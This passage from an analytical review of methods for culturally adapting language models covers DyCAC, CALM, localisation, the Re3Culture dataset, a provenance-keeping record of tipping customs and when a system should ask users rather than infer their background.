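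1. Read the cues. The model notes facts, the speaker's apparent intentions and emotions, and signs of style such as directness or respect for rank.
2. Choose candidate countries. It picks the countries or regions that seem to match the speaker best from a database of Hofstede's national profiles. Each profile has six scores, one of them for individualism. On later turns, the model drops poor matches and proposes new ones.
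3. Weight the candidates. The model gives each country two numbers between 0 and 1. The prior is how plausible it is that the speaker comes from there, given the cues and the previous turn's profile. The fit is how natural the speaker's words would be for someone from that country. A country's weight is its prior times its fit, divided by the total for all the candidates.
4. Average the profiles, using these weights.
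5. Blend in the observed style. The model also scores the speaker directly on the same six scales, and the system mixes these scores with the average.
6. Turn the result into advice. Scores below 35 count as low and scores above 65 as high. With high individualism, for instance, the model should present choices in terms of personal benefit, and with low individualism in terms of harmony and shared outcomes.

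An example with invented numbers shows how this works for individualism.

| | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fit | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Prior × fit | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Weight | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Individualism score | 90 | 30 |

The weighted average is 90/3 + 2 × 30/3 = 50. If the model scores the speaker's own style at 70 and the system weights both parts equally, the final score is 60.

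A score of 60 is in the middle band, so the advice is to balance personal benefit against the effect on relationships. The average of 50 would have led to the same advice, but the observed 70 would have counted as high. In this example, the guess about countries overrides what the speaker's own words suggest.

The weighting resembles Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence, but it counts some evidence twice. Bayes' rule takes the prior from what was known before the new evidence, whereas in DyCAC both the prior and the fit depend on the latest message. Suppose two countries, A and B, are equally plausible at first, and a remark is three times as natural for someone from B as for someone from A. The weights should then be 1/4 and 3/4. If the remark fully affects both the prior and the fit, the weights become 1/10 and 9/10, a far stronger conclusion than one sentence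 supports.

### How much the cultural part adds

Dai and colleagues' main test was SOTOPIA, in which two characters with private goals act out scenes such as negotiations. The overall score averages seven ratings, including believability, keeping secrets and reaching one's goal. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored 3.56 on its own and 3.80 with DyCAC, but only 3.61 when DyCAC's cultural part was removed.

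No single part of the system can be credited with most of the 0.24 gain, because the parts depend on one another. Considered alone, culture seems to account for 0.19 of it. But removing the system's memory lowered the rating by 0.15, and removing the step that reads the cues lowered it by 0.16, so the losses add up to more than the whole gain. The test also provides little evidence about adapting to people, because another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played the other character and GPT-4o gave the ratings.

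One of the scenes is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects can betray the other or stay silent. The other character first stresses that one of them could go free, and DyCAC leans towards the profile of the United States. When the character later wants to cooperate, DyCAC moves to a more collectivist mixture. A simpler explanation is that the character changed its mind about the deal. In 70.4% of the SOTOPIA conversations, the top-ranked country changed more than twice. Nobody's background changes that often in one conversation, so the country names must mostly be shorthand for tone.

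In the other test, CEDAR, a model must identify which of 14 emotions a short story evokes, and the expected answer depends on the language. The table shows Gemma3-12B's scores averaged over seven languages.

| Method | Stories with pictures | Text only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided | 30.0 | 31.4 |
| Third-person role-play | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Single best-matching country profile | 35.0 | 41.2 |
| Blended profiles and observed style | 37.6 | 41.9 |

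On the text-only stories, the single profile added almost ten points, and blending added less than one more. With a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B, blending added 0.5 points for stories with pictures and 1.1 for text-only stories. Most of the benefit therefore came from the kind of fixed national profile that DyCAC was meant to improve on. CEDAR also has one expected answer per language and no conversation, so it can't test whether updating from turn to turn helps.

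Dai and colleagues acknowledge that Hofstede's scores describe whole countries or regions and miss subcultures. In the studies that Taras and colleagues pooled, most of the variation in such scores lay within countries. Guessing a country from someone's style can also be stereotyping. A user who writes "I should check with my parents first" may be seventeen or borrowing money from them. If the system takes this as a sign of a collectivist country, it also applies that country's scores for hierarchy, rules and restraint, though the user has given no hint of their views on these. Dai and colleagues describe the result as a set of preferences and not an identity, but in one of their prompts they ask for the "most likely countries or regions of cultural origin".

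A developer could leave out the countries and use only the observed style. This version would need less computation, since DyCAC scores every candidate country twice on every turn, but none of the reported comparisons tests it. A test should measure whether the answers suit the person better, because Zhong and colleagues found that a conversation can move a model's answers away from the group's typical ones without bringing them closer to the individual's.

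### CALM: building culture into the model

In *CALM*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) criticise CultureBank for relying on hand-made rules and treating culture "as static labels". Their alternative adds trained components to an existing model, Qwen3-32B. These components first separate what a text is about from explicit cultural signals, such as idioms and titles, and from implicit ones, such as tone and indirectness. Training then pulls texts from the same culture together in the model's internal space and pushes texts from different cultures apart.

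Next, specialised subnetworks process the signals along three dimensions: how much a speaker leaves unsaid, how people handle politeness and social distance, and which values determine what is appropriate. Shen and colleagues call the combined result the model's cultural identity state. After drafting an answer, the model estimates which culture the draft reflects and compares that estimate with the identity state. If the two differ too much, it revises the answer once.

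The method still depends on labels, because the training pairs come from texts with the same country or language label and the component that checks the draft learns to predict such labels. The check could make answers more stereotyped. If the internal state represents a typical Norwegian, the check might flag a good answer for the parent who allows sweets every day as a mismatch.

| Test | Task | CALM | Strongest rival listed |
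| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CultureAtlas | Judge cultural statements true or false (F1) | 89.1 | GPT-4, 93.1 |
| CREHate | Predict whether people in a country find a post hateful (accuracy) | 83.7 | GPT-4, 78.2 |
| EMGSD | Detect stereotypes (macro F1) | 85.3 | BERT, 82.8 |
| UniVaR | Tell apart the values expressed in different languages and cultures (accuracy) | 23.0 | UniVaR's own model, 18.7 |

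The hate-speech result is the most relevant to context, because annotators from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judged the same posts and sometimes disagreed. CALM beat GPT-4 by 5.5 points on the full set, but by only 1.5 points (94.1 against 92.6) on posts where all of a country's annotators agreed. Most of its advantage came from disputed posts, where the answer counted as correct is the one that a majority of a few annotators chose.

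All four tests have fixed answers, and none involves a conversation or a user whose needs become clear over time. The comparisons also leave out an unmodified Qwen3-32B, so it is hard to tell how much of the performance comes from the new components. Removing the self-correction loop lowered CALM's CultureAtlas score by 3.8 points, and removing the part that combines the cultural signals lowered it by 9.0. This suggests that these parts help within the design, but not that the design beats a good ordinary model.

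CALM has about 33 billion parameters and needs over 67 GB of memory to run. As with any fine-tuned model, a reviewer can't simply delete a wrong statement from it. Shen and colleagues warn that the fixed dimensions may oversimplify cultures and that nobody should use the system for advice on sensitive matters. They leave cultural change over time to future work, so "dynamic" here means only adjusting to a text.

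In their opening example, an assistant recommends beef to a user from Varanasi, a Hindu holy city, and makes them uncomfortable. Many people there don't eat beef, but the city also has a large Muslim population. The assistant could more simply ask, "Is there anything you don't eat?" That question would work for all of them, and for a vegan from Texas.

### Localisation: one application, one audience

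Zhou and colleagues propose a more modest goal than general cultural competence, which they call localisation. They suggest handling culture the way software companies handled language. Those companies were adapting their products for other countries long before machine translation was any good, because they only had to translate the text that a particular program needed. With localisation, the developer has to name the application, the audience and the expected behaviour. The developer of a food app, for example, can know in advance that it has to ask about diet, because the app has a single purpose.

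The relevant differences between users may then have little to do with nationality. For a healthcare chatbot, patients' knowledge of medicine may matter more, and the developer can address gaps in it by having the chatbot explain terms. Whether a system should adapt to a user's background also depends on its purpose. A recipe app can replace an ingredient that is hard to find in the user's country, but a healthcare chatbot that adapts to a patient's background may stereotype or stigmatise them. Zhou and colleagues recommend "cultural humility" for such a chatbot, which in practice means assuming little and letting patients explain what matters to them.

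Localisation also makes decisions visible. A website with a "Spanish" version rarely lets readers choose a regional variety, so someone has decided whose Spanish to use. Similarly, the developer of a travel app with a page on etiquette in Japan has decided whose advice to use, and should at least be able to say whether it comes from Tokyo restaurant staff or from American tourists.

Designers also have to decide what kind of speaker the program should be. Zhou and colleagues describe an AI-generated podcast in which one host mentions old films that "your grandma might watch". A human host could build rapport this way by drawing on family experience, but a program has none. A chatbot that tells a tourist "we never tip here" is similarly presenting itself as a local when it isn't one. It would be more honest to say "Most visitors report that restaurants don't expect tips", which also shows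 where the claim comes from.

The drawback is that developers must repeat the work for each application. A company with a recipe app, a travel app and a tutoring program needs three sets of interviews and tests, and must keep all three current. Users also go beyond the intended purpose, for example when a tourist asks the travel app how to write a condolence message to a host who has just lost a parent. A general chatbot has no defined audience, although its developer can still localise a few frequent tasks, such as travel etiquette. Zhou and colleagues support their case with an analogy and examples, but do not test whether localised systems serve people better.

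### Asking people what matters in a given system

Once the developer has chosen an application, someone still has to decide which values it should respect. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) argue for a two-way process rather than taking these values from a general survey. Developers would ask people which of their cultural values matter for a particular system, and users would help shape how they interact with it. They cite research showing that attitudes to AI depend on the application. For example, some marginalised communities trust medical AI more than researchers expected, and countries differ sharply over military AI.

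Their own experiment tested how the form of a request changes a model's answers. They asked GPT-4o to answer 72 two-option survey questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India. It either picked an option, reasoned before picking one, or gave its opinion in a scenario such as an editorial or a radio interview. The table shows how similar its answers were to those of real respondents, with 1 being a perfect match.

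| Country | Option only | Reasoning first | Scenario | Scenario answers with no clear choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 28.8% |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 40.3% |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 31.1% |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 32.3% |

Within a country, the highest and lowest scores differ by only 0.05 to 0.08 and the confidence intervals overlap, although the pattern is the same in all four countries. The last column shows a bigger effect. When GPT-4o wrote freely, it took neither side in about a third of cases, and the scenario scores exclude those answers. So a multiple-choice test of a model's values may not predict what it writes in an editorial. Some of the undecided answers may have been good, since an editorial can reasonably present both sides.

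Bravansky and colleagues point out that they used one model, one task and one theory of culture. They didn't ask anyone which values a system should respect, so their central proposal remains untested, but it would be easy to try on a small scale. The developer of a travel assistant could ask twenty travellers whether they mainly want to avoid giving offence, save money or do as locals do, since each aim leads to different advice on tipping. The developer should also ask a few waiters, since the advice affects them too.

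### Describing what an act means

A travel assistant could respect its users' priorities and still give them a rule without explaining it. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, want models to produce "thick outputs", a term based on Geertz's thick description. They borrow his example of a twitch and a wink, which are the same movement of the eyelid but mean different things. Similarly, an answer about a returned tip should say that staff return money and explain what the gesture may have meant.

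They set three conditions: the model must use a representation of culture limited to one context, be able to express layers of meaning, and tie its answers to what the user's message implies. They conclude from the third condition that cultural alignment is a property of a single exchange, not of a model in general. A score of 90% on a cultural quiz would therefore be weak evidence that the next user will get suitable advice. They recommend watching how people use a system in real situations and asking users from different backgrounds how they understood its answers.

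Orlowski and colleagues offer an argument but no experiment, and they accept that researchers still have to develop the methods and tests. Observing real use is slow, and results from one clinic or hotel may not apply to another. A model can also make an answer look thick by inventing an explanation. The traveller in CultureBank's story never learned why the owner returned the tip, so explaining it in terms of honour and hospitality would be guesswork. A model can safely give richer explanations only if its sources contain them, which is a good reason to record what participants say an act means and to note when nobody has explained it.

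### Re3Culture: values from defined communities in real situations

Re3Culture, a dataset from October 2026, contains explanations of this kind. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. To decide who qualified, the researchers considered ethnicity, residence, language, family background and how people described themselves, as well as nationality. They then sought a mix of ages, genders, regions and ethnic groups.

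Participants chose a question from a prepared pool, which came partly from CultureBank and real conversations with chatbots. They could use a question only if they rated it at least 4 for importance to their culture, distinctiveness and plausibility in real life. They picked and ranked the values that mattered for the answer, wrote the answer, and listed what someone should avoid saying or doing. They did this once from their own point of view and once based on what they thought their community expected, two perspectives that CultureBank's agreement level mixes. The dataset covers more than 6,000 questions and keeps each person's answers separate.

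Several results bear on how to design a cultural knowledge base:

- General questionnaires hardly predicted people's priorities in particular situations. A participant's own questionnaire put pairs of values in the right order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the weakness may come from the language model that translated participants' chosen values into the questionnaire's categories.
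- Priorities depended on the subject. Conformity ranked above self-direction in questions about law and rights, but far below it in questions about personal life choices.
- People of different ages, regions or ethnic groups within one culture differed almost as much as whole cultures did (0.31 against 0.35 on the paper's measure). Small subgroups give noisier estimates, which exaggerates the first figure somewhat.
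- The same answer could rest on different values. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation. The first cared about accuracy, while the second cared about public safety and social order.

Yao and colleagues also looked at an earlier dataset in which people chose between chatbot answers and explained why. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A developer who trains a model on such choices will mostly teach it to be helpful and fluent, even when the conversations are about controversial subjects.

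Recruiting and interviewing people costs far more than downloading comments, and the dataset still covers only four Asian cultures. Because its questions must be distinctive, it also leaves out habits that people share with their neighbours, as the "#cultureshock" hashtag does. Screening for a consistent cultural background may exclude recent migrants and people with mixed backgrounds, for whom fixed labels work worst. The experiments analyse the answers people gave, so it is unclear whether a model that uses those answers would give better advice.

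### A tipping record that keeps its context

Most projects can't run interviews on this scale, but they can still improve records made from online comments. CultureBank's entry on tipping in Japan went wrong because it mixed up visitors with locals, and whether people tip with how tips are received. The invented record below separates these, using the earlier example of twenty comments, four of them about private guides.

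| Field | Restaurants | Private guides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act | A foreign visitor leaves a cash tip | A foreign visitor gives a cash tip |
| Place | Tokyo 9, Osaka 4, not stated 3 | Kyoto 3, not stated 1 |
| Speakers | 9 visitors, 4 foreign residents, 3 locals | 4 visitors |
| Dates | 2019–2021: 10; 2022–2023: 6 | 2022–2023: 4 |
| Is tipping usual there? | Yes 0, no 13, not stated 3 | Yes 1, no 0, not stated 3 |
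| How do recipients react? | Return it 7, accept it 1, not stated 8 | Accept it 4 |
| Speaker's own view of tipping | For 2, against 6, not stated 8 | For 3, not stated 1 |
| Meaning given | Price already covers service 2, not stated 14 | Thanks for a long day 2, not stated 2 |
| Sources | 16 comments by 16 people under 6 videos | 4 comments by 4 people under 3 videos |
| Last checked | By two Osaka waiters, May 2026 | Never |

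CultureBank requires at least five statements, so it would have left out the private guides. Here they remain as a linked exception, with a warning that no guide has confirmed it. Readers can also see that only three locals commented on restaurants and that hardly anyone explained why staff return the money.

A model should receive a short note instead of the whole table. Software can generate the note from the table: "In comments from 2019 to 2023, most people said that restaurants in Japan don't expect tips, and several said staff returned them. Four visitors said that private guides accepted a tip." The note leaves out scores, which a model could misinterpret. If a user disputes the note, a reviewer can check the comments to see whether the software interpreted them incorrectly or the custom has changed.

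The source field should point to the original comment, its replies and the post it answered. Zhou and colleagues recommend studying comment threads for moments when people share or contest a norm, along with signals such as votes and the labels Reddit users attach to their names. A local's reply that "this only happens in tourist areas" may be more informative than the comment it answers.

Keeping sources creates a privacy problem that a summary partly avoids. People who posted about a holiday didn't agree to have their comments kept permanently in a database, and a searchable quotation can identify them. The builder can store a comment's identifier and the speaker's role, keep the text where only reviewers can read it, and delete it when the author deletes the post. Some records will then lose part of their evidence, so the counts need regular updates. The extra fields also take more work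 to fill in, and many will contain only "not stated". Even with these fields, the record contains nothing from people who never post.

### When to store, search, ask or infer

Most cultural questions don't need a record this detailed, and a stored record is the wrong tool for some of them. The table suggests when to use each method.

| Method | Use it when | Example | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
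| Store | The custom changes slowly, official sources seldom cover it, and members of the group can check it | Who gives red envelopes to whom in Guangdong | The record goes out of date or hides exceptions |
| Search | The answer changes and a dated source exists | Whether a bus company accepts cash | Old advice, or web pages that repeat stereotypes |
| Ask | The answer depends on the person, or a mistake would hurt | What a family wants at a funeral | Too many questions tire the user |
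| Infer | The user has given a clear hint and can easily correct a mistake | Celsius or Fahrenheit | The hint leads to guesses about unrelated traits |

Asking and inferring compete most often. Let *p* be the chance that a guess is right for this user, *H* the harm if it is wrong and *C* the bother of answering a question. Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *H* > *C*

If a guess is 80% likely to be right, the model should ask the user whenever a mistake would be more than five times as bad as one extra question. The numbers will always be rough, and the probability *p* must describe the current user, so an agreement level of 0.8 from five TikTok comments can't be used in its place.

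Many requests need more than one method. Suppose someone writes, in English, "Dinner in Osaka tomorrow with my new boss. Do I tip?" A stored record covers tipping customs at restaurants there, and a search can show whether the restaurant adds a service charge. The model can infer that the user wants the answer in English, but not which country they come from. It should also ask who is paying, because if the boss is, the user needs advice on how to thank them.
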